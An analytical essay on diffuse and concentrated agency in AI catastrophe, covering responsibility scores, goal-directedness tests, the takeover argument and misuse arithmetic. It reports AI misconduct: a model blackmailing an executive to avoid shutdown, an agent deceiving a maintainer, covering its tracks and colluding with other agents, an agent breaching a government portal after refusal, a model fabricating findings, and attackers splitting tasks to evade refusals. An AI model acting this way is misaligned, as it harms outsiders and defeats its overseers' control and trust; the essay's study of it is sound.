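In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern propose a score between 0 and 1 for how far an outcome depends on one actor. In their opening example, Mr. B runs against Mr. G in an election. If Mr. B wins by 6 votes to 5, each of his supporters made the difference, because he would have lost if any one of them had voted the other way. If he wins 11 to 0, no single vote made a difference. Under the simple rule that a cause is something without which the result would not have happened, the 11 to 0 victory has no causes. Chockler and Halpern remark that people do call the cause "diffuse" in such cases.

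Their solution is to count how many other things would have to change before the actor's choice became decisive. The degree of responsibility is

1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of such changes. An actor who isn't a cause of the outcome scores 0.

In the 11 to 0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides, making it 6 to 5, before a given voter's vote became decisive, so k is 5 and each voter scores 1/6. In the 6 to 5 election, k is 0 and each of the six majority voters scores 1, while the five who voted for Mr. G score 0. If Mr. B won by 1,001 votes to 0, each supporter would score 1/501.

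The same formula applies to five laboratories that all deploy a dangerous AI system. Any one deployment may be enough to cause the harm, if each system would help anyone who asked to make a lethal virus. Or the harm may require all five, if society can cope as long as one laboratory still offers a safe alternative. There are also cases in between.

| Deployments needed for the harm | Others that must hold back first (k) | Score of each laboratory |
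|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1/5 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 |

When the harm requires all five deployments, each laboratory scores 1, as a sole culprit would. A score of 1 means that the actor could have prevented the harm by itself, though many others may have had the same power. Chockler and Halpern suggest an engineering use for the score. A part scores 1 if its failure alone would stop the system from working, so designers who want a reliable system try to keep every part's score low. A disaster in which each laboratory scores 1/5 is reliable in the same sense, because it still happens if any four of them do not deploy.

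Chockler and Halpern acknowledge this limitation. A voter who decides an election by 1 to 0 and a voter on the winning side of a 100 to 99 result both score 1, though the second may feel that the responsibility is more diffuse. They say "degree of criticality" might be a better name, and mention work on an alternative based on the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the participants. In simple cases like these, each actor's share is the fraction of all possible joining orders in which its arrival brings about the result. If any one deployment is enough to cause the harm, the first laboratory to deploy always brings it about, so each of the five gets 1/5. If the harm requires all five deployments, the last laboratory always brings it about, and each again gets 1/5.

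The Shapley value therefore distinguishes five laboratories from a sole culprit, who gets 1. But it gives the same result for a harm that any laboratory could have prevented and one that none could have prevented alone. No single number separates concentrated from diffuse causes, so an analyst needs both numbers. Even together, they don't show whether the laboratories followed a common plan, since five laboratories that conspired would get the same scores as five that acted independently.

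Unequal contributions raise a further problem. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch and another dumps 100. The porch can bear only 999 pounds, so it collapses. Chockler and Halpern give both people a score of 1/2 and propose weighting the formula by the size of each contribution. But by their own definition both people should score 1, since either could have prevented the collapse by staying away, and weighting doesn't change that. Weights help only when either load alone would have caused the collapse. If the porch could bear just 50 pounds, the weighted scores would be 0.9 and 0.1.

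Before a disaster, nobody knows how many deployments it would take to cause it. Chockler and Halpern therefore average the degree of responsibility over the situations the actor considers possible, weighted by their likelihood. They call the result the degree of blame, though it leaves out much that matters to moral guilt. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle has live bullets and none of them knows which. The marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but if each thinks all ten rifles equally likely to be the live one, they all have a degree of blame of 1/10. A laboratory that thought the harm equally likely to take one deployment or all five would average 1 and 1/5, giving a degree of blame of 0.6.

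### Finding an agent

These scores apply to things without goals as well as to people. A rotten beam can score 1 for the collapse of a house. To find out how much agency lies behind a harm, one must also judge whether anything involved was pursuing a goal.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour, an approach he called the intentional stance. We can predict a chess program more easily by assuming it is trying to win than by following its code, but assuming that a falling stone wants to reach the ground adds nothing to the predictions we get from physics.

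*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. This distinguishes them from things that only look purposeful, such as the paper's example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. An engineer trying to stop the water might have chosen that very rock, but it would not adjust if the pipe were wider.

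They illustrate this with a mouse standing on ice between two squares. It moves in the direction it chooses 75 percent of the time and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time and otherwise on the left, so a mouse that chooses right gets it 70 percent of the time. If the experimenters put the cheese on the left 90 percent of the time instead, choosing right succeeds only 30 percent of the time. A mouse that learns of the change and switches to the left is an agent by this definition.

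A thermostat is a harder case. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch the heater on when the room is cold, so by itself it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat most AI systems trained by trial and error in the same way, since such a system usually adapts only if someone trains it again. The distinction is less clear for language models, because a model that reads that one of its tools has changed can alter its plan without retraining.

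MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. They predict a system's behaviour twice, first assuming that it pursues a particular goal with some level of skill, then assuming that it acts at random. The score is how much the goal improves the prediction. Suppose a mouse goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time and away from it 20 percent. A random guess gives each move a probability of one half, whose natural logarithm is −0.69. The best prediction based on wanting cheese gives the two moves their true probabilities, and the logarithms average −0.50. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's score. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two moves. One that always runs away from it scores the same, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be random.

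The score depends heavily on which goals the researchers think to test. A system pursuing a goal they did not test may look aimless, so MacDermott and colleagues warn that a low score may reflect a lack of evidence rather than a lack of goals. On the other hand, any system that always responds in the same way looks perfectly devoted to the goal of performing those actions. Researchers also need to try out other behaviours in the system's surroundings, which is easy in a simulated maze but rarely possible in a real electricity market.

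Skill can also be mistaken for effort. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) compare what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it fully used its abilities, which they estimate from simpler tasks. In one test, the model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks after measuring each block imprecisely. If random choices would give an average height of 15 centimetres and the model's abilities would allow 18, a tower of 17.4 centimetres scores (17.4 − 15)/(18 − 15), or 0.8. Most of the models they tested in spring 2025 did not fully use their abilities, often because they took too few measurements. Those models are now well behind the best, so the finding may not hold for current ones.

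All these tests rely on behaviour, and a system with harmful goals might behave well for as long as that served them. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore also examined a model's internal activity while it moved through a grid towards a goal square. From that activity they could reconstruct a rough map of the model's position and the goal's, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with the map. Some of its behaviour was harder to interpret. In grids with a key but no door, it picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs. The study tested one fairly small model in a simple setting, and Arghal and colleagues acknowledge that there is still no established method for attributing goals to AI systems. They also cite an argument that behavioural measures fail when several agents interact,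 as they usually do when agency is diffuse.

### What counts as one actor, and compared with what?

All four tests depend on how one divides the world into actors. Suppose a single laboratory causes a disaster by releasing a system, and any 60 of its 100 employees would have been enough to release it. The laboratory scores 1. Each employee scores 1/41, because 40 colleagues would have to refuse before that employee's refusal could stop the release. The same event therefore looks concentrated if the actors are companies and diffuse if they are employees. Common ownership also changes the scores. Suppose five laboratories each deploy a system, and any one deployment is enough to cause the disaster. If one owner decides for three of the laboratories, there are three actors, and each scores 1/3 instead of 1/5.

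Kenton and colleagues describe a similar difficulty inside a single machine. In a common design for learning systems, an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates how much reward each action will bring. A detailed description of this system has two agents, one seeking a high rating from the critic and the other seeking accurate estimates, while a coarser description has one agent that seeks reward. Both are correct, but someone who uses the detailed description and fails to treat the actor as an agent could wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence its reward. The method can also merge agents that ought to be separate, such as a person and a robot that share exactly the same goal.

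In the blackout cases, the test's result depends heavily on which actor one picks. The assumptions in the table are that ten colleagues could replace the officer, and that 300 bidders held back power when 200 would have been enough to cause the blackout.

| Version of the blackout | Actor | If the actor had acted differently | If a typical replacement had taken over | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
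| Rogue agent | The AI agent | No blackout | Blackout only if the new agent misreads its task too | 1 |
| Sabotage | The group of six | No blackout | No blackout | 1 |
| State attack | One officer | Blackout | Blackout | 1/11 |
| State attack | The government | No blackout | Depends on the new government's aims | 1 |
| Market | One bidder | Blackout | Blackout | 1/101 |
| Market | The market operator | No blackout, given larger reserves | Blackout, if other operators plan the same way | 1 |

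The market operator scores as high as the saboteurs, although it was trying to keep the power on. Tests that change or replace actors show who could have prevented a harm, but that actor may not have been working toward it. Tests for goals distinguish the two. If the grid company repaired the first flaw, the saboteurs would look for another, whereas the operator's decision about reserves was never meant to cause a blackout.

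The results also depend on which alternative we imagine. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy never misses, so his would have broken it a moment later. If we imagine that Suzy didn't throw and that Billy's rock still didn't touch the bottle, as in fact it didn't, the bottle survives and she scores 1. If we rule out that scenario because Billy would not have missed, whether the bottle breaks depends on Suzy only once we also imagine that Billy didn't throw, and her score falls to 1/2.

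Laboratories with rivals waiting to replace them are in Suzy's position. Suppose again that the harm takes five deployments, and that a sixth laboratory will step in if any of the five withdraws. If we imagine one withdrawing while the sixth stays idle, each of the five scores 1. If we assume the sixth would step in, each scores 1/2, and with ten laboratories waiting each would score 1/11. A laboratory that says "someone else would have done it" is making a claim about which alternatives are realistic, and one can check it by looking for rivals who were ready to act.

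People's sense of what is normal also affects which alternatives they consider. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refined definition of causation that accounts for this. If four laboratories test their systems thoroughly and a fifth does not, most people would probably name the fifth as the cause of a disaster that testing could have prevented. If none tests, the fifth laboratory's omission looks ordinary, even if its system is the one that fails.

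## How could a single AI system cause a catastrophe?

A single system can do great harm without pursuing anything, if it has a fault and is given a job in which the fault matters. Ihor Kendiukhov describes a minor example from OpenAI in *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, a March 2026 post ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people). While reorganising code, engineers accidentally reversed a model's training reward. The company had told its human raters to give sexually explicit text very low marks, so the model learned to produce as much of it as possible in reply to any prompt. The team was asleep and discovered the mistake only after the training had finished.

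A mistake by a model still in training can't do much damage, but the same mistake could be disastrous in a system that people already depend on. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, give stock markets and military decisions as examples of areas so critical that even a narrow AI (one that is good at only one kind of task) could threaten humanity, but only if its interests conflicted with those of humans. A false missile alarm, though, could start a war even if the warning system had no interests. In such cases the danger depends on how much people let the system do unchecked and whether they can undo it in time.

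Ordinary safety engineering deals with failures of this kind fairly well. If three independent checks each catch nine faults out of ten, only one fault in a thousand gets past all three. An agent weakens this protection because it tries again when a check stops it. At the same odds, a hundred attempts would give it about a 10 percent chance of getting through, and more if it learned from its failures.

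### The takeover argument

The best-known argument about a single AI concerns a system with a great deal of agency. Its main source is the work of Nick Bostrom, but Vold and Harris found that its defenders had rarely set out its premises explicitly, so they did so themselves. In a slightly different order from theirs, it has four steps:

1. An AI system has a goal that its makers did not intend.
2. Whatever the goal is, the system has reasons to gain resources and avoid correction.
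3. The system becomes far more capable than people and than other AI systems.
4. This lead gives it a decisive advantage, and nobody can stop it.

The first step relies on Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", which holds that a system's intelligence is logically independent of its goals. He defines intelligence as skill at predicting, planning and working out how to achieve an end. Some critics find it absurd that a brilliant machine would pursue a foolish goal. The writer Michael Chorost objected that an AI able to imagine covering the Earth with solar panels would know that doing so was wrong. Defenders reply that it might know this and still not care. They also cite David Hume's argument that facts about how things are cannot establish how they ought to be, so an AI might learn every fact about the world without arriving at a moral rule.

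The thesis shows only that a bad goal is possible. To argue that one is likely, defenders point to how hard it is to state what we want. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig imagine a robot vacuum cleaner whose designer rewards it for the amount of dirt it picks up. The robot learns to dump the dirt and clean it up again. In another of Russell's examples, people ask a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans, and it finds a chemical reaction that works but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the air. Real AI systems also find unintended ways to earn their rewards. Vold and Harris leave open whether this is evidence about more intelligent systems, which might understand their instructions better. But better understanding would help only if the system's goal was to do what its makers meant.

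The second step is the "instrumental convergence thesis", the idea that some things are useful for almost any goal, so very different agents have reasons to seek them. In Bostrom's example, a superintelligent AI has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible and takes over the Earth's resources to do it, including those that people need to survive. It also has a reason to resist its owners, since it would make fewer paperclips if they switched it off or gave it another goal. The AI doesn't need consciousness, anger or a lust for power to act this way, though some AI researchers, including Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, have complained that such stories give machines human motives.

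This step assumes that the goal is open-ended and that the system plans far enough ahead to see what would help. An AI whose goal was to make only a hundred paperclips by Friday would gain little by seizing a steelworks. Developers may also be able to remove such tendencies. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who described them in 2008, said they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

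The third step originally depended on an "intelligence explosion". The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better successor, which could design a better one still. The main dispute is whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder. Suppose the first improvement raises a system's ability by 10 points on some scale. If each later improvement is half the size of the one before, the total gain never reaches 20 points, but if each is a fifth larger, the total passes 1,000 points after seventeen improvements.

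Nobody knows which pattern would hold. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has speculated that every form of intelligence runs into a "wall" of growing complexity. The philosopher David Chalmers lists other possible obstacles, such as a shortage of the resources needed for upgrades, or an AI that decides further improvement isn't worthwhile. He says no argument conclusively rules these obstacles out, but he thinks it's far from obvious that any of them would arise. More recent versions of the takeover argument don't depend on an intelligence explosion. In these versions, the system doesn't have to improve itself, because people have their own reasons to keep improving AI.

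For the fourth step, Bostrom defines a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. An AI that used such a lead could form what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. (A singleton need not be an AI or do any harm. A world government could be one.)

Vold and Harris use "decisive strategic advantage" more loosely, to mean ability well above the human level in some relevant field. This makes the premise easier to accept, but it supports a weaker conclusion. For example, the owner of a chess program that far outplays any human can still unplug it. To show that people couldn't stop a system, one has to show that it surpasses them in the skills that matter in a struggle for control, such as persuasion, hacking or strategy, and that it can use those skills in the world.

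Defenders often support this step with a comparison to gorillas, whose survival now depends more on people than on anything gorillas do. The usual explanation is that people are more intelligent. The comparison is imperfect because gorillas didn't design humans, choose our goals or test us before releasing us. But people who build a system can't always foresee what it will do. When AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, it made winning moves that its engineers had not expected and struggled to interpret.

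Vold and Harris conclude only that people could build such a system, and in 2021 they rated the risk as very low. People can disagree widely about how likely it is that all four steps hold. If each step has an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance of all four is about 41 percent, but at 30 percent per step it is less than 1 percent.

Critics sometimes object that particular takeover stories are unlikely because they contain many details that all have to come true. *Some conceptual highlights from disjunctive scenarios*, an online essay, accepts this but argues that there are many paths to disaster, any one of which would be enough. If ten independent paths each had a 3 percent chance, the chance of at least one occurring would be about 26 percent. But the paths to a takeover aren't independent, since nearly all of them need an AI with a harmful goal. If developers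 can prevent that, they block most of the paths at once.

### Goals, rivals and gradual progress

Some critics object that AI systems don't have goals stable enough for a takeover. A language model can play whatever character its instructions describe, and it may start each conversation with no memory of the last. Others make the stronger claim that a superintelligent AI would be too unpredictable for anyone to say anything about its goals. Defenders answer this stronger claim by using instrumental convergence to predict an AI's behaviour without knowing its final goal. Even so, Vold and Harris admit that it may be impossible to predict a future AI's motives, which is a problem for both sides.

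The weaker claim counts more against scenarios in which a system follows a plan for years, because its goal would have to survive updates, new instructions and thousands of separate conversations. For a harmful act that takes three days, the goal only needs to last that long. Developers also often give many instances the same instructions, so a goal can persist even though the instances share no memory.

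Another objection is that rivals would keep any one system in check. Other companies and governments will have AI too, and they can use it to find intruders or repair weaknesses. In the discussion of *The bullseye framework*, a post against predictions of AI doom, one reader argues that a general-purpose AI tends to improve at almost everything at once, as it did between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Another replies that a high IQ also helps people with many kinds of tasks, yet the chance of finding someone who outperforms 99.9 percent of workers in every important field is tiny. The second reader doesn't expect one AI to do this either, especially when the workers it has to beat include other AIs.

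A single AI system may be more like a large workforce than a single worker, since it could run as a vast number of copies, as a reader's comment on *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* points out. Companies are disorderly and wait for a few people to make the key decisions, whereas the copies might work together much more closely and share what they learn almost at once. If so, one unusually united workforce would be competing against everyone else. But rivals can copy their own systems too, so the argument is incomplete without a reason why one system would be more capable or have far more computers.

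Gradual progress makes such a lead harder to get. If AI ability doubles every year, a developer three months ahead of its rivals has a lead of about 19 percent. If it doubles every month, the lead is eightfold. People who expect one system to pull ahead usually expect progress to become very fast at some point, while those who expect several systems of similar strength usually don't. Slow progress would also give people more chances to catch a misaligned system while it was still weak, although the system could become widely used in the meantime.

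### Disaster without a decisive advantage

All three objections are somewhat weaker if the defenders are careless. Kendiukhov argues that most takeover stories are written to convince readers who assume that people would respond sensibly, so the AI in them has to be brilliant. He asks instead what a moderately capable AI could do to a civilisation that responds badly to new threats. He imagines systems that are slightly better than people at some kinds of science but cannot rapidly improve themselves, have no decisive advantage and would be caught by a competent civilisation.

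In his main example, such AIs openly work with human sympathisers to develop a dangerous virus. The work is slow and some of it appears on public blogs, but the people who object have no power, and those in power are busy or think the concern is overblown. He also lists a government that orders a laboratory to switch off its safety measures, and a company that leaves out a safety technique because it would raise costs by 2 percent.

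His evidence that people would respond so badly is mainly a set of embarrassing incidents at AI companies, such as the reversed reward. In another incident, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory connected an AI agent to her email. It began deleting her messages and ignored her attempts to stop it, so she had to run to her computer and halt it by hand. These incidents show that experts make elementary mistakes, but not how often they make them or whether the same people would be as careless once lives were at risk.

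One commenter objects that without a superintelligence, an AI disaster is much less likely to kill everyone. AI research depends on chip factories, laboratories and working software, so a large enough disaster might stop AI development while many people were still alive. Kendiukhov's argument is therefore a better reason to expect catastrophe than extinction, and it also weakens the claim that people are safe until some AI has a decisive advantage.

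### What single systems have done

*Agentic Misalignment*, published by Anthropic in June 2025, tested whether models would act against the people they work for. Researchers put sixteen models from several developers in charge of email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model read that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs. In another version, the researchers asked the model to consider whether the situation was real. It attempted blackmail in 55 percent of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those where it said it was being tested. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to protect themselves, so these rates don't show how often a model would attempt blackmail in ordinary use. Opus 4 has since been followed by several newer models,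 which may behave differently.

In July 2026, an AI system acted against real people during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies advanced AI. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its staff were comparing two simulated computer networks on which models solve security challenges. They ran seven models 122 times in total. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

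| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

About one in five of the Mythos 5 runs went beyond the task. But AISI traces most of the actions to one sustained effort by a single agent, so the 19 actions amount to far fewer than 19 independent pieces of evidence. In the most serious case, the agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press a maintainer to accept the change. When someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier messages to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

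The testers had made this easier by giving the agents internet access, switching off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and never telling the agents not to deceive outsiders. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the task. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation. It is also uncertain how far the main agent recognised that it was acting against real people, according to AISI's technical report, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (Willison (2026)).

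Whatever it believed, the agent adjusted its plan when people got in its way, which is good evidence of agency. It also chose to use deception, which nobody had suggested. It tried to get accounts and allies that were useful for its task, which supports a modest version of the argument's second step. But AISI set the task, so the case is weak evidence that AI systems form goals of their own. No agent tried to break out of its test environment or attack AISI's systems, and the staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alarm.

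Other AIs may not act as a check on a single system, because systems with the same task may have more reason to help than to report each other. In the runs, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

A month earlier, an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website, in what Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government site. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent was looking up public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) summarises documents later tabled in parliament, which show that the agent first tried and failed to get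 non-public data from another health agency. It then turned to a statistics portal run by Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files. In September, ministers had described the agent's contact with the first agency as entirely normal.

The damage was small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". As in the AISI runs, the agent was pursuing a task that people had given it, and OpenAI said its models had taken actions the company did not intend. The agent lacked some of the safeguards of public models, so the case is weak evidence of how often a public model would do the same.

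The response was slow. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, almost two months after it happened, while reviewing billions of test and training runs. It had begun that review after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. It waited until 10 September to email the agency responsible for Medicare, which noticed the message the next day, 84 days after the breach. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that in November the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that would require companies to report such incidents quickly. It was still unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law.

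Neither incident involved anything like a decisive advantage. A single volunteer or employee reviewing code stopped the worst of the AISI cases, and the Australian agent got into an old portal that held no personal records. The 84 days give some support to Kendiukhov's view that an AI needn't be brilliant to escape notice. But an outdated statistics site is a poor guide to how well governments protect power stations or weapons, where a breach would matter far more.

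## How could a person, group or state cause a catastrophe with AI?

The agents in the AISI and Medicare cases went too far with ordinary tasks. When people misuse AI, they intend the harm and use the AI for skill or labour that they would otherwise lack. Making a model follow instructions more faithfully doesn't help against misuse and may make it worse, since attackers also want a model that follows their instructions.

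Misuse of AI could cause a catastrophe in two ways. Thousands of people with few resources might each gain the means to kill on a large scale, and only one of them would have to try for a catastrophe to happen. Or someone who already has great power, such as a president or the head of an AI company, might use AI to replace the people who could refuse to cooperate.

### Many people, each with a small chance

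Mass killing usually takes skill as well as malice. Someone who wants to release a deadly virus has to make or obtain it, and people who can do that have generally trained for years among colleagues who might notice something odd. Few people have both the wish and the ability. AI could change this by answering the questions a beginner would otherwise take to a supervisor, or by finding the mistake in a failed experiment. The world would then be much closer to the situation Bostrom describes, in which mass destruction is easy.

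If each of N people acts with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that none of them acts is (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one acts is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose each person able to cause a catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of trying. With 100 such people, the chance that at least one tries is about 10 percent. With 1,000 people it is 63 percent, and with 10,000 it is almost certain that at least one will try.

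Most attempts may fail. If only one in twenty works, each of the 1,000 people has a 0.005 percent chance of causing the catastrophe, and the total chance of a catastrophe falls from 63 percent to about 5 percent. AI could raise it again. If AI made each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the total would rise to almost 7 percent. If it instead gave ten times as many people the ability to try, with the same success rate, the total would rise to 39 percent.

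The formula assumes that people decide independently, but often they don't. One widely reported attack may inspire others. For the same average risk per person, this makes both years with no attacks and years with several more likely than the formula suggests. A single safeguard might also stop many attackers at once if they all depend on the same AI model.

The arithmetic makes it harder to say where the agency lies. After an attack, it is plainly concentrated, because one person did it and it would not have happened without him. But the danger beforehand is spread over all 1,000 people, and arresting one at random would barely change the 63 percent chance of an attack.

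Complicated attacks also tend to fail at some step. If a plan has ten steps and each works 80 percent of the time, the whole plan works about 11 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, it works about 60 percent of the time. Rehearsal could raise the odds of each step, as it does in the story by Critch and Tsimerman, where terrorists practice in a simulated world. The simulations also make more people want to attack. Players compete on leaderboards to commit the most shocking simulated atrocities, until killing everyone becomes an ordinary topic of conversation. The story is invented and depends on a simulator accurate enough to show how a real attack would fail, but AI could affect people's willingness to attack as well as their ability.

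### Actors who mean well

The same arithmetic applies to people with good intentions. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several people could each take some step alone, and each has to judge whether it would do more good than harm. The person most optimistic about the step is the most likely to take it, and the more people there are, the more likely at least one is badly mistaken.

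Suppose twenty laboratories have each discovered a method that would help people make vaccines but would help poisoners more, so that publishing it would do harm on balance. Each laboratory has a 5 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it should publish. With one laboratory, the chance of publication is 5 percent. With twenty, the chance that at least one publishes is 64 percent, although every laboratory is careful and wishes the world well. If they had agreed to publish only when a majority was in favour, the chance would be negligible. (This too assumes that they make their mistakes separately. Twenty laboratories that ask the same AI model for advice might all be wrong together.)

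Giving everyone a veto would cause the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic laboratory could block a discovery worth publishing. The curse is worst when a decision can't be reversed, as when a company puts a powerful model online for anyone to download and keep.

### What beginners can do in a laboratory

It is far from clear that AI can supply the missing skill. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this on 153 volunteers with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory methods. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the volunteers worked on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial was of a kind not known to cause disease. Of the volunteers, 77 chosen at random had access to leading AI models and the internet, while the other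 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group each volunteer was in.

Four of the 77 volunteers with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). A difference that small could easily be chance. On individual tasks, the group with AI usually did a little better. The widest gap was in growing human cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without it, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The group with AI also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely,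 to 2.62.

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because keeping a dish of cells sterile is easier to learn by watching someone do it. The AI models often gave wrong answers in the task that involved assembling DNA, and beginners have trouble noticing such errors. Over the weeks, the volunteers who had AI lost some faith in it, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

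The trial rules out less than its main result suggests. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 12 percent of volunteers to succeed without AI and 27 percent with it. So few succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. That lead could matter if real attackers had more than eight weeks and could keep trying.

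Other features of the trial made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. Staff provided the laboratory and materials, and volunteers did the tasks separately instead of taking one project from start to finish. Even a much higher success rate wouldn't have shown that a beginner could set up a laboratory in secret.

The trial is also limited by its models, which all date from August 2025 or earlier. One of them, Claude Opus 4, was well below the level at which it could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, according to *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's September report on abuse of Claude. Anthropic doesn't make the same claim for its current models. It has blocked research that could have led to biological weapons and put stronger limits on such research in its latest models, according to a September 2026 news report carried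 by the radio station WDBO. The blocked attempts show that some people are trying to do this research, but we can't tell from them how close anyone came to succeeding.

### Hackers with an AI workforce

Hacking requires no manual skill or laboratory, so AI can do much more of the work. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. A handful of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work on its own.

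People chose the targets and made the main decisions, such as when to start exploiting a weakness and what data to steal. In one example, the AI worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. If each attack took ten minutes of the operator's time for every four hours of the AI's, one operator could in principle run 24 at once.

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work. The operators got around this by claiming to be security professionals testing their clients' defences, and by dividing the attack into small jobs that each looked legitimate. The AI did most of the work without being given the whole plan. It also made false claims, reporting passwords that didn't work and "discoveries" that were already public, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The percentages are Anthropic's estimates,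 based on what it could see of its own model, and the company has an interest in showing both that the model is capable and that it polices the model well.

GTG-1002 was well resourced, but Anthropic reported in 2026 that the group's way of working had spread to every kind of attacker the company investigated. A French-speaking activist, using stolen access keys, attacked European political parties, news organisations and think tanks, and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. A group based in Hunan, China, with at least two undergraduate members, targeted roughly fifty organisations. Its AI agents searched network equipment for unknown flaws and found more than a dozen possible ones in a month.

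AI also helped established spies. A group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage used AI agents to check whether security software recognised its tools. When it did, the agents rewrote the tools until the software stopped recognising them. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they aren't typical of misuse. None of the hacking cases involved Anthropic's most capable models.

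In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, a study for Anthropic, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined a larger sample of 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score, and the share with medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the period to 56 percent in the second, though better detection may explain part of the rise. The attackers' technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score, as one would expect if AI can substitute for skill.

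The score measures how worrying an account's activity was, not whether an attack worked. Most of the attackers used AI mainly to prepare. About 69 percent had it develop tools such as malicious software, but only 6.5 percent used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. Guru and colleagues found that this 6.5 percent had the highest average scores.

The evidence that AI can replace skill is therefore much stronger for hacking than for biology. These cases involved theft, extortion and spying, which are serious for the victims but fall far short of a catastrophe. Similar methods might do far more harm if used against hospitals or power stations with equally weak defences.

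### States and their weapons

Governments can already hire skilled people, so AI mainly helps them work faster and on a larger scale. Anthropic's 2026 report includes six cases of people using Claude for weapons programmes or for the research and purchasing behind them. Three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen.

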